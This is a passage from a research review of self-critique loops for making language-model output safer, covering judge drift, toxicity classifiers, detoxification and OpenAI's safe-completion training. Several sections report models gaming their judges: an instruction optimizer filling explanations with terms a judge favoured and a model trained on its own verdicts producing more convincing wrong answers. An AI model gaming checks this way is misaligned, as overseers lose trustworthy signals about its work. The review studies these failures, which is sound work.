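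The drift was weaker with GPT-4. It still scored the essays higher than humans did, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Essay quality is also a matter of taste, unlike whether a text leaks a name, so the experiment applies best to harm in tone and implication, which a critic also has to judge by general impression.

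### Evidence from newer models

The closest newer evidence comes from maths and code, where an answer key or software tests can replace human raters. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judge them itself. Zhou then used hidden tests to check which programs worked. With a single program per problem, the share the model accepted was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When Zhou took the program the model rated highest of the 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share that passed barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Choosing among rewrites had the same effect in the earlier example, but these programs were independent attempts, not revisions of one draft.

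Zhou found an even larger gap after training. Qwen3-4B learned from its own verdicts on its answers to school maths problems. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without reasoning first. After training, judges from three model families all accepted wrong answers to 255 questions on which they had not all accepted the earlier answer. On 117 of these, none of the three had accepted it. The model was producing more convincing errors, and a selection effect cannot explain the change because the test questions were the same before and after training.

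The size of such a gap has a limit, which follows from simple accounting:

gap = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

The gap can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong, even if the judge accepts all of them. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, 84% of its answers were right before training, and the gap afterwards was only 9 points. Likewise, in revision the gap can't be larger than the share of revised texts that are still harmful. A critic's approval can therefore be badly misleading only where the reviser often fails to remove the harm, as it may in a dual-use text that has to stay useful.

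Drift is also not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the training with another model, Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose without a matching gain in accuracy in only three of five runs. *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025) used a model to refine farming advice for rice growers over ten rounds, with crop scientists and language models scoring the results. Both groups' scores rose at first and then fell, so the language models did detect the decline. Their average went from 4.78 to 6.21 in round 4 and back down to 5.18 in round 10.

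Results from training do not show how much drift to expect from revision. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of seeking a judge's approval: training a model, choosing among its outputs, and rewriting its instructions. It does not give a general ranking of the three by risk, partly because much depends on where the judge's errors are.

### From 23.1% to 80.0% without better work

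Wahi's production report describes a case of the third method. A model reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings, and a judge decided whether each explanation matched one from a human reviewer. Another model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the reviewing model's instructions to raise the pass rate. The final instructions led the reviewing model to fill every explanation with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewing model became no better at finding faulty clauses.

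Nobody had told the optimizer which terms raised the judge's score. It began using them because they raised the score more easily than better analysis did. The same could happen in a safety loop if the critic rewards cautious wording. However, the contract case is a single result from small test sets, and its loop revised instructions, not finished texts.

Rewriting the scoring guide did not improve a judge's agreement with reference ratings in another task Wahi tested, which was rating the quality of 54 pieces of software. Four rewrites, including stricter definitions and caps on the score for known defects, left exact agreement between 42.6% and 46.3%, compared with 46.3% for the original guide. Agreement rose to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score, with the guide's wording unchanged. Human engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 items, and a model tuned to agree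 with them had rated the rest, so these figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another. Wahi did not test the rewritten guides in the setting that produced the rise to 80.0%, so it is unknown whether a better guide would have prevented it.

### When later rounds make things worse

Repeated critique can spoil good answers as well as miss bad ones. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) used eight sets of maths and multiple-choice questions with known answers, and judged critiques by whether the corrections that followed were right. When six models criticised and corrected their own work, five got worse, with changes in average accuracy ranging from −5.1 to +3.3 points across the six. Most models corrected few wrong answers and changed many more right answers to wrong ones.

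The exception was o1-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. On one set of college maths questions, its score rose from 20% to 44% after it criticised its own work. This gain may partly reflect its low first score, since the other models started between 40% and 46%.

Over several rounds, Llama 3.1-70B, Mistral Large and a maths version of Qwen2.5-72B got steadily worse. The general version of Qwen2.5-72B stayed about the same, and o1-mini kept its advantage. Self-Refine's gains had shrunk from round to round, and these results show that repeated revision can also make performance worse.

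A critic may object to things that are not wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) studied a model that repeatedly corrected its own transcriptions of tables. When the model acted on a false criticism, the transcription got worse in 13 of 16 cases. When it acted on a valid one, the transcription improved 92% of the time. The link between false criticisms and decline was weaker, at 13 of 20, when the researchers labelled the criticisms themselves. The last revision in the grocery-store example from *Constitutional AI* also followed a false criticism.

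None of these tasks measured harm, but they show that fixing the number of rounds creates a risk, because the loop keeps revising after the critic can find no more real problems.

### Wording that sways safety judges

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also measured how much an apology can sway a safety judge. They added one to the start of a reply, changed nothing else, and asked the judge which version was safer. The two versions were always equally safe, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one almost every time, with a net preference of 97%. GPT-4o's net preference was 83%. Command R had a net preference of 49% for the version without the apology, and the larger Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

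The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared replies from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. Rewriting replies to be longer, with the same meaning, changed it by less than 2.5 points. Tone also had little effect in *Style Over Substance*, where the judges assessed single replies.

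These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. A very small preference can decide which of two nearly identical texts a judge picks, but it changes whether a judge labels a single text harmful or harmless only if the text was a close call. A loop that compares each revision with the version before it most resembles the test with the largest effect, so a reviser that only adds an apology could win round after round. The judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may no longer hold.

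### What reduces the drift

The easiest remedy is to give the critic a separate context, so that it reads each version without the earlier exchange. Pan and colleagues' results support this directly, but only for GPT-3.5 and with few essays. Their history-free judge also did not guide any revisions, so the results cannot show whether a reviser would have learned to write what that judge rates highly. Song's newer results are mixed. On a measure that combines the errors found with the accuracy of the findings, a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the same session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which is not significantly lower than the fresh session's score.

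A separate context should help most if models favour their own writing, and the evidence for that bias is also mixed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that replacing a few words with synonyms makes judges favour their own answers less, mainly because they no longer recognise the answers as theirs. But *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) found no such bias when a program had already confirmed that a correction was valid. Across 85 drafts, models rejected 15.3% of valid corrections to their own work, while other models rejected 20.4% of the same corrections. The study could not rule out a small effect, and it covered only simple rules such as using a required word. The bias may matter more when the critic has to judge a vague quality such as tone.

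Using a different model as the critic has somewhat better support. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems and revise any solution that a reviewer rejected. It solved 52 without review, 58 when it reviewed itself and 64 when the reviewer was gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. Only the gain from 52 to 64 was statistically significant, and the difference between the two reviewers was not. Gemini rejected 85% of its own wrong answers but also 35% of its correct ones, while gpt-oss-20b rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. The other model therefore helped by raising fewer false alarms, not by finding errors that Gemini missed. Review by a third model, too weak to solve the problems, changed no final answers.

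Different models can also miss the same problems. In Zhou's experiments, a panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong maths answers after training, even though all three had to agree. When the panel's approval became the training goal, a fourth judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, 85% instead of 56%. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got better results from panels whose members had opposite biases, but apologies still influenced even their best panel. Approval from a new model is therefore weaker evidence that harmful content was removed than it seems, particularly if that model also judges by how safe the text looks.

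The strongest evidence supports using an outside check that does not depend on appearances. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an evaluator's answers eventually became much less accurate while its reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this. Zhou had the judge write its own answer before assessing the one in front of it, which cut the share of wrong maths answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%. This works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming problems, the same instruction helped a larger judge but made the smallest one slightly worse. Wahi's system used fixed rules that no model could overrule, and these blocked or reversed 13 changes in about 50 rounds. There was no comparison run, so it is unclear how much drift they prevented.

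All of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Harmful text rarely has an answer key, but an inference test can supply one when the tester knows what the revision was meant to hide. The result does not depend on how cautious the text sounds. The tester should also keep the questions and results from the reviser, because using them to guide the next revision would make the test another critic.

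## Toxic and biased language after self-correction

Repeated self-correction lowers toxicity scores, but in an early experiment the model often left the toxic phrase in place and wrote harmless sentences after it. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, gave the open model Mistral 7B up to ten rounds to improve its own text without telling it what was wrong. After the first draft, they asked the model only to evaluate the toxicity of its last version and write a less toxic one, so it critiqued and revised in a single step. They chose a version of the model without safety training because such training can affect how well self-correction works.

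### Ten rounds with Mistral 7B

Two of the three tests measured bias with multiple-choice questions. In Winogender, the model chooses a pronoun for someone known only by a role such as secretary or visitor, and "they" counts as the unbiased answer. BBQ uses questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two friends is better with children. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is that one cannot tell. On both tests the model did best in the first round and did not improve after that, partly because each later prompt told it to keep its answer if it was very confident. A multiple-choice answer also has no wording to soften, so these results are little help in judging whether revision removes bias or only rephrases it.

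The third test, RealToxicityPrompts, gives the model the start of a sentence to complete. Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google, scored the completions, and the average score kept falling for several rounds. Liu and colleagues examined 300 randomly chosen cases. In 87% of them, the model tended to repeat its previous version, often with the toxic phrase, and add harmless text at the end. In the other cases, it gave no meaningful answer, repeated the question or never changed its text. The 87% includes every case that followed the general pattern, whether or not the final text still contained an insult.

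One published example is a news item about a goalkeeper's suspension for calling an opposing team "a bunch of cowards". The second version repeated the item word for word and added that many people had found the remark toxic and that the player had apologised. The third version repeated all of this and added a sentence about the effect on the team. The insult was still there after ten rounds of self-correction.

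This is dilution, because Perspective rates a text as a whole and the additions may have lowered the score without any change to the insult. Perspective was not the critic in this loop, so even an outside check can miss dilution. A tester can guard against this by also scoring the original toxic passage separately in each version.

It is less clear that the model should have removed the insult. A report on the suspension has to explain what the player said, and quoting an insult is not the same as using it. The added criticism makes it clearer that the reporter does not endorse the remark. But the model also added a claim that the player apologised, which nothing in the first version supports.

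Dilution is worse when the information itself is harmful, as it was with Menke and Tan's models, because dangerous instructions work just as well with a warning attached.

### What the model's internal states can show

Liu and colleagues also looked for toxicity inside the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers called *hidden states*. They trained a simple classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic comments and took from it the direction in the space of hidden states that corresponds to non-toxic text. They then measured how closely the model's hidden states pointed in that direction, on a scale where 0 means the same direction, 1 means unrelated and 2 means the opposite. In the later layers, the highest (worst) value was about 1.03 and the lowest (best), with self-correction, was about 0.98.

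Because the shift was so small and the model kept repeating toxic phrases, they proposed that moral self-correction is *superficial*, meaning that the model follows the instruction to produce more moral text without identifying what was wrong with the original.

Liu and colleagues concluded that self-correction changes the associations between words but leaves the stored bias in place. Part of their evidence came from two kinds of model component. Attention heads, which combine information from different words, became less biased or toxic over the rounds of self-correction in all three tests. Feed-forward layers, which many researchers regard as the model's store of knowledge, ended up more biased than without self-correction in the multiple-choice tests and only slightly less toxic in the writing test.

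The repeated insults are much better evidence for this hypothesis than the hidden states. In the writing test, the researchers measured the hidden states for the model's input, which included the earlier drafts from the second round on. A model has to represent an insult to remove it, so signs of toxicity in those hidden states do not show that the next version will be toxic.

One of their own experiments shows that a model can score perfectly on a bias test while its hidden states still show bias. With a general instruction to avoid bias, the model answered 63% of the Winogender questions correctly. When the instruction told it to answer "they", it got all of them right, but the measured bias in its hidden states did not disappear.

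It is also hard to tell whether a shift of 0.05 is small. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically differ from "unrelated" by about 0.016 on this scale. The shift is about three times that size, though the comparison is rough because hidden states are not random. Small differences of this kind were informative in the bias tests, where a classifier could use the hidden states under two instructions to predict, with 88% to 98% accuracy, whether the second instruction would correct a wrong answer given under the first.

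Liu and colleagues tested only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and left open whether the hypothesis holds when a critic gives specific feedback, as in Self-Refine. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, supports part of the hypothesis. It reports that moral self-correction relies on shortcuts in the data used to teach it. It also describes models that can detect immoral content in their output but have difficulty identifying its cause. A critic with that weakness may object to a text without making it clear to the reviser what to remove.

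### Why the scores settle

The improvement eventually stops. *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, June 2024) reported that toxicity scores settled within about six rounds on average. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, October 2025) presented the same result with more analysis. The model, a descendant of Mistral 7B called Zephyr-7B, again had ten rounds to make its text less toxic. On bias questions, it reached its best result after one round.

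They argue that repeated moral instructions activate what they call a moral concept in the hidden states, which makes the model less uncertain. As uncertainty falls, they say, the model's successive versions become more alike, so the score stops changing. In the writing test, they measured uncertainty by how much the meaning varied among possible answers to the same prompt.

As evidence, they used changes in the hidden states between two rounds to predict whether uncertainty would rise or fall. The prediction was correct for about 83% of 400 test prompts, which shows that hidden states and uncertainty are related but not that one causes the other. In another test, they inserted immoral instructions in rounds 2, 5 and 8. The hidden states immediately became more toxic, even after several rounds of moral instructions, so the earlier rounds had given the model little protection against a bad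 instruction.

Liu and colleagues consider the result strong evidence for the superficial hypothesis because the model relies only on what it already knows. But a model could also remove an insult using only what it already knows. Stable scores don't show whether it did, since a model that repeats the same insult in every version would also produce them. Developers who stop the loop when scores level off, as some do, can infer that further rounds are unlikely to help, but not that the harm is gone.

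### Harm without offensive words

The scores also depend on whether the classifier can recognise implicit harm. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) collected replies from language models, had three people label each one as toxic or not, and ran the toxic ones through five classifiers. One published reply, which presented factory work in the Industrial Revolution as good for children, scored 3.0% on Perspective. Another reply scored 5.3%.

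Perspective did well only when the harmful text used offensive words. It missed 14% of the tweets in a collection chosen for offensive keywords, but 72% of the toxic texts from *ToxiGen* (2022), a set of machine-written statements about minority groups that are mostly harmful by implication. It missed 97% of the toxic replies that Wen and colleagues obtained from GPT-3.5. The best of the five classifiers, a general language model asked to judge the text, still missed 58%.

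Wen and colleagues looked for hard cases, so these figures do not measure how often ordinary revision produces such text. However, they show that text with a low score can still be harmful. A loop that uses Perspective both as its critic and for the final evaluation could get an almost perfect result without removing any of the implicit harm.

Training on such examples makes classifiers much better at finding them. Wen and colleagues added 4,000 labelled toxic replies to a small classifier's training data. The classifier then caught 82% of the toxic replies from GPT-3.5 and 79% of those from a second model, compared with 36% and 10% for a similar classifier trained without them. It also did slightly better than before on an older test set, with 78% against 75%. These figures don't count harmless text that the classifier wrongly flagged. The test replies came from the same models as the new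 training examples, so the gain may be smaller for other text.

### Keeping the meaning and dropping the toxicity

Many researchers study *detoxification*, which means rewriting a toxic text to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. The two goals are compatible when only the wording is toxic. "Those idiots in Finance lost the invoice again" can become "Finance lost the invoice again", which keeps the complaint and drops the insult. The goals conflict when the meaning is harmful. "Left-handed people are too stupid to be managers" can become "Left-handed people may need extra support before they can manage others". The new sentence is polite but still implies that left-handed people are less capable, and a reviser can't remove that idea without changing the meaning.

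Hate speech often has this second form. *LLM in the Loop* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to build ParaDeHate, a collection of hateful texts paired with harmless rewrites. The model rewrote each text, then judged whether the meaning had survived and whether any toxicity remained. It refused to rewrite 4,103 of the 11,905 texts, and a more detailed prompt recovered only 474 of those. Yuan and colleagues had seen similar refusals in an earlier trial with ordinary toxic text, and suggested that the texts might be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable". The people who wrote the rewrites for ParaDetox, an older collection of rude messages, had also found some texts impossible to detoxify without changing their meaning.

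A refusal is only weak evidence that no harmless version exists, since a different prompt changed the outcome in 474 cases. The refusals account for every text missing from the final 8,276 pairs, so GPT-4o mini apparently never rejected one of its own rewrites when it checked them.

Yuan and colleagues then compared several ways of treating the hateful texts. One model classified each result as toxic or non-toxic, and a second program scored how closely its meaning matched the original's, with 1 for an exact match.

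| Treatment of the hateful text | Share classified as non-toxic | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31% | 1.00 |
| Toxic words deleted | 65% | 0.96 |
| Rewrite by GPT-4o mini | 98% | 0.74 |
| Rewrite by a smaller model trained on ParaDeHate | 95% | 0.78 |
| Toxic words replaced by an older automatic method | 95% | 0.26 |

The classifier accepted nearly a third of the hateful texts before any edits (first row), so a pass rate of 98% does not mean that 98% of the rewrites are harmless. Deleting toxic words more than doubled the pass rate while leaving the measured meaning almost intact. Some of those deletions may have removed all the harm, but a sentence can often still demean a group without its slur.

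The similarity score does not distinguish between meaning that should be kept and meaning that should be removed. A rewrite that keeps the contempt and drops a harmless detail could score the same as one that removes the contempt and keeps the detail. On the ordinary rude messages in ParaDetox, a model trained on human rewrites scored 0.85 for similarity, and one trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites scored 0.70. The second model could have scored lower because it removed more of the harm or because it changed harmless content unnecessarily.

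Hazardous information usually remains hazardous if a revision keeps its meaning, so success at detoxification is weak evidence that a similar loop can make dangerous instructions safe.

### A rewriter that checks its own words

Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, had models revise their text as they wrote it. The model first lists words that often signal toxicity in its own output. Whenever it produces one of these words, it checks whether the text so far is toxic and, if so, rewrites it before continuing. In tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, at most 0.02% of the rewritten texts scored above 50% for toxicity on Perspective. Without the procedure, 34% to 40% of the models' completions did.

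These near-zero Perspective scores are less impressive because Zhang and colleagues took their prompts from ToxiGen, and Perspective missed most of ToxiGen's toxic statements when Wen and colleagues tested it. Perspective may have improved since 2023. The large fall in scores shows that the models removed most of the toxicity Perspective can detect, but implicit harm could remain.

The model's own check has a similar gap. It runs only after a word from the list appears, so the model never examines a harmful sentence that avoids those words. The lists include some common words, such as "not", which makes the check run more often. Even when the check runs, the model may not recognise the harm. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the four models, scored 0.93 at separating toxic from harmless texts on ToxiGen, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.69 on tweets that people had labelled for implicit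 hate.

A rewrite can soften the tone of a statement but keep an unfair judgement or weaken a useful one. Two of the examples that Zhang and colleagues gave the models show this. One changes "These students are lazy" to a statement that the students "may benefit from additional motivation and support". This removes the insult but still suggests that they lack motivation. The other changes a statement that an idea is dumb and will not work to one that it "might need some refinement". This is kinder, but it gives less warning to someone who needs to know that the idea will fail.

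Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the rewrites to the original texts. This reduced the share of toxic completions from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B, again as measured by Perspective. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a related approach that rewrites the training corpus itself.

### What human readers found

Human raters have evaluated some of these methods, but their ratings rarely show how much implicit harm a rewrite removes. One of the more useful results comes from *CausalDetox*, in which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified the attention heads most responsible for toxic output and adjusted them while the model was writing, rather than revising the text afterward. With Llama 3 8B, this lowered the average toxicity score by 23% to 28% on three datasets, two of which mainly contain implicit toxicity.

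The scores came from Detoxify, a classifier that, according to *IF-GUIDE* (2025), learned mostly from openly toxic text. Wang and colleagues therefore also had two people rate a sample of 60 outputs without knowing which method had produced them. The average human rating fell 23%, from 0.240 to 0.184, which is close to the change Detoxify measured. The agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small. With 60 outputs per method, the drop would be roughly from 14 toxic outputs to 11. The raters also gave each output a single toxicity rating, so the ratings do not show whether implicit harm fell as much as open insults. Wang and colleagues warn that subtler harm "might persist".

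*IF-GUIDE*, which reduces toxicity during training, offers some evidence that implicit harm can fall too. On a classifier trained to detect implicit toxicity, the original model averaged 0.548 and the treated model 0.245. Filtering words lowered the score only to 0.450, which fits the idea that removing offensive vocabulary leaves much of the implicit harm behind. But this evidence depends on the classifier, and a classifier of the same general type missed 75% of the toxic GPT-3.5 replies in Wen and colleagues' study.

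Other human evaluations compare methods with each other. In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022), people judged the new method's rewrites of subtly biased posts less toxic than those from two older methods. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation* (2024), five annotators ranked the output of four methods by toxicity. Such comparisons can identify the best method, but its rewrites may still be almost as harmful as the originals.

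Human editors were far stricter than GPT-4o mini was with its own work. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a dataset of rewrites that the Chinese model Qwen-Max drafted and people corrected. The annotators accepted 482 drafts as they were and edited 1,085, so only 31% of the rewrites they kept needed no changes. They discarded another 2,856 cases as too toxic and marked 709 as non-toxic. Some edits may have had nothing to do with toxicity, because the rewrites also had to keep the emotional tone of the original.

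A better test would have people rate each text before and after revision, without knowing which version they were reading. It would need several raters per text, since people often disagree about implicit harm. The annotators for *ToxiGen* agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters could also say what the writer seems to think of the group being described. If readers of the polite sentence about left-handed people still conclude that the writer considers them unfit to manage, the revision has changed the tone without removing the harm.

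## Hazardous information after abstraction or reframing

When a text is dangerous because of what it teaches, legitimate and malicious readers often need the same sentence. For example, an invented bakery called Linden's is famous for the crust on its rye loaves, and the method is a trade secret. A model writing notes for a new apprentice drafts: "Bake the loaves for 20 minutes at 230 degrees, rest them overnight, then bake them for another hour at 120 degrees." If the draft also insulted the apprentice, a reviser could delete the insult without losing anything useful. But the apprentice needs the baking instructions to do the job, and a rival bakery could use them to copy the loaf.

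*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to people who want to get around unjust rules, has a useful test for this kind of knowledge, which is whether someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to do harm in a completely different context. Someone could easily do this with Linden's method, since it works in any kitchen.

False information is easier to revise because the truth can replace it. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), a model rewrote bad medical advice to be accurate, keeping its tone and approximate length. The average score for bad advice fell from 81.0 to 1.7. Another 685 texts only paraphrased the bad advice, and a judge scored them about as bad as the originals (82.9 against 81.6). But hazardous information is usually dangerous because it is true, so correcting an error in Linden's notes would only help the rival.

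If the reviser can't correct the harmful content, it can give a more general account (abstraction) or answer a safer question (reframing) instead of deleting the whole answer.

### How OpenAI trains models to give partial answers

OpenAI has trained models to do both since GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Earlier models such as o3 learned to judge the request and then either answer fully or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, o3 fully answered a technical question about fireworks materials but refused a more suspicious-sounding prompt for the same details.

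*Safe-completion training* evaluates the answer instead. In the first stage, a model reads OpenAI's safety policy for the topic and picks one of three types of response: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with an explanation and alternatives. OpenAI then trains the model on these responses without showing it the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory.

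The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and receives a reward for each:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Safety and helpfulness are both scored from 0 to 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy gets 1 for safety, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and a borderline or minor violation gets a score in between. An answer can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked or by offering good alternatives and a clear explanation. The table applies the formula to the bakery, using assumed scores.

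| Answer to a question about Linden's crust | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| "The secret is a second, cooler bake." | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| A guide to keeping any rye loaf crisp at home | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The guide gets the highest reward, but only narrowly. If the hint about the second bake scored 0.9 for helpfulness, its reward would be 0.63, higher than the guide's. Multiplying the scores rules out severe violations, but an answer with a minor violation can still get the highest reward if the violation makes it sufficiently more helpful.

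OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity. Under the old policy, models refused requests that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that came too close to doing so. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, and a general overview is usually allowed. When OpenAI grades its models against this policy, a high-level answer therefore counts as safe partly by definition.

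### Fewer failures, and milder ones

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two pairs of models. One pair resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a model graded the answers.

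GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others, with a small decline on malicious requests about illegal activity. Some of GPT-5's advantage on malicious prompts therefore probably came from something other than the new training. Safe answers to malicious prompts also became more helpful in the controlled pair, by more than a point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal gets the lowest score on that scale, so politely offering alternatives is enough to produce some of that gain.

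A separate grader, which did not see OpenAI's policy, rated how harmful the answers were. Severity matters most for biology, where more detail can make an answer more dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the two models were about equally safe on these prompts, but the one with safe-completion training scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

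The fall from 42.7% to 14.7% covers only the answers that were still unsafe, so it does not show that individual answers became milder. A selection effect could produce the same fall. Suppose o3 gave 100 unsafe answers, 43 of them serious. If a new model answered 33 of the serious cases safely and changed nothing else, 10 of the remaining 67 unsafe answers would be serious, or 15%. Yuan and colleagues suggest instead that the model redirects the user or leaves out concrete detail in its unsafe answers, which would also fit the data. Either change would be an improvement, but only a prompt-by-prompt comparison could distinguish them.

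Human reviewers, who did not see the policy either, supported the main result. They compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of answers safe with safe-completion training and 87% with refusal training. The share of answers rated clearly unsafe fell by half in the first comparison and by a third in the second. These ratings are the best evidence in the study that the gain does not depend on OpenAI's own definition of harm. However, the reviewers judged how risky an answer seemed, and nobody tested what a reader could learn from it.

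### High-level answers were often unsafe

A study of 20 models suggests that leaving out the details is a poor safeguard. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts, each based on a single task. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version, for 805 prompts in all. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four people reviewed the result. The sets cover seven areas of harm, from fraud to hazardous substances, and six types of task, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

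The models ranged from the small Qwen3 4B to GPT-5.4. Uppaal and colleagues sorted the models' answers to the dual-use prompts into four response modes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded each answer for harm. The percentages are averages across models, and the examples are from the invented bakery.

| Response mode | Example | Share of answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss Linden's methods." | about 2% | too few to report |
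| High-level answer on the original topic | "The secret is a second, cooler bake." | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete answer to a safer task | "Here is how to keep any rye loaf crisp." | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct answer | The full method | 21.60% | 52.06% |

High-level answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, while reframed answers were unsafe about a third as often as direct ones. But reframed answers were so common that they still made up a good part of the unsafe answers. Multiplying each type's share of all answers by its unsafe rate gives roughly 13 high-level, 10 reframed and 11 direct unsafe answers in every 100 answers.

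An offer of a safer alternative needs its own safety check. In *ALTSTEER*, a method for steering models from a refusal towards a constructive alternative, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) measure the share of alternatives that are themselves unsafe. They call this the leakage rate, which is different from the belief-based leakage score described earlier. If 80 of 100 answers offer an alternative and a quarter of those are unsafe, only 60 offer a safe one. An answer that starts with a refusal can also be unsafe. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes responses that declined a request and then gave detailed guidance on surveillance systems.

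### Why a general answer can keep the secret

How well abstraction protects information depends on which part the reader lacks. A professional baker at the rival firm knows how to choose an oven temperature and could work out Linden's baking times with a few trial loaves, but doesn't know that there is a second bake. "The secret is a second, cooler bake" gives that baker the missing idea without any numbers. A beginner would learn much less from it. Abstraction therefore protects less against readers who need only the idea than against those who also need the steps. A response reframed as a guide to keeping bread crisp has no reason to mention the second bake.

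Uppaal and colleagues similarly suggest that high-level answers can keep the prompt's risky framing and reveal mechanisms, weak points or strategy. Their results by task type fit this explanation. Models were most likely to stay safe across all three versions of a request when it asked for a plan or procedure, and much less likely when it asked for an explanation or help with troubleshooting, where the cause of a problem may itself be the sensitive fact. Among areas of harm, results were worst for hazardous substances and private data.

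The disagreement about high-level answers is partly over what counts as safe. The scoring guide in *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people seeking information, fails an answer if it brings a malicious reader measurably closer to their goal, even if the answer is incomplete. It passes an answer that stays conceptual and leaves all the key steps to the reader. The hint about the second bake meets both conditions, because it brings the rival much closer to the loaf but contains none of the steps. OpenAI's policy would probably allow many such answers, so an answer can pass OpenAI's evaluation and fail a stricter one without either grader making a mistake.

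### Does the response mode cause the difference?

In OpenSafeIntent, the models decided how to answer each prompt, and they may have given high-level answers mostly to the riskier ones. The figures therefore do not show that turning a high-level answer into a reframed one would cut the risk by two thirds. High-level answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, even though leaving out detail should not make an answer more dangerous. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that models answered directly when a prompt looked milder.

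In principle, differences between prompts could account for the whole gap. Suppose that 10% of answers to easy prompts and 80% of answers to hard prompts are unsafe, regardless of response mode. If 69% of the high-level answers but only 12% of the reframed ones were responses to hard prompts, the unsafe rates would be about 58% and 18%. Such an uneven split seems unlikely, but a smaller imbalance could still explain part of the gap.

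Part of reframing's advantage also comes from its definition, since an answer counts as reframing only if it moves to a safer task. A failed attempt to reframe might fall into another category. A fairer comparison would have a reviser write both an abstraction and a reframing of each hazardous draft, then grade both.

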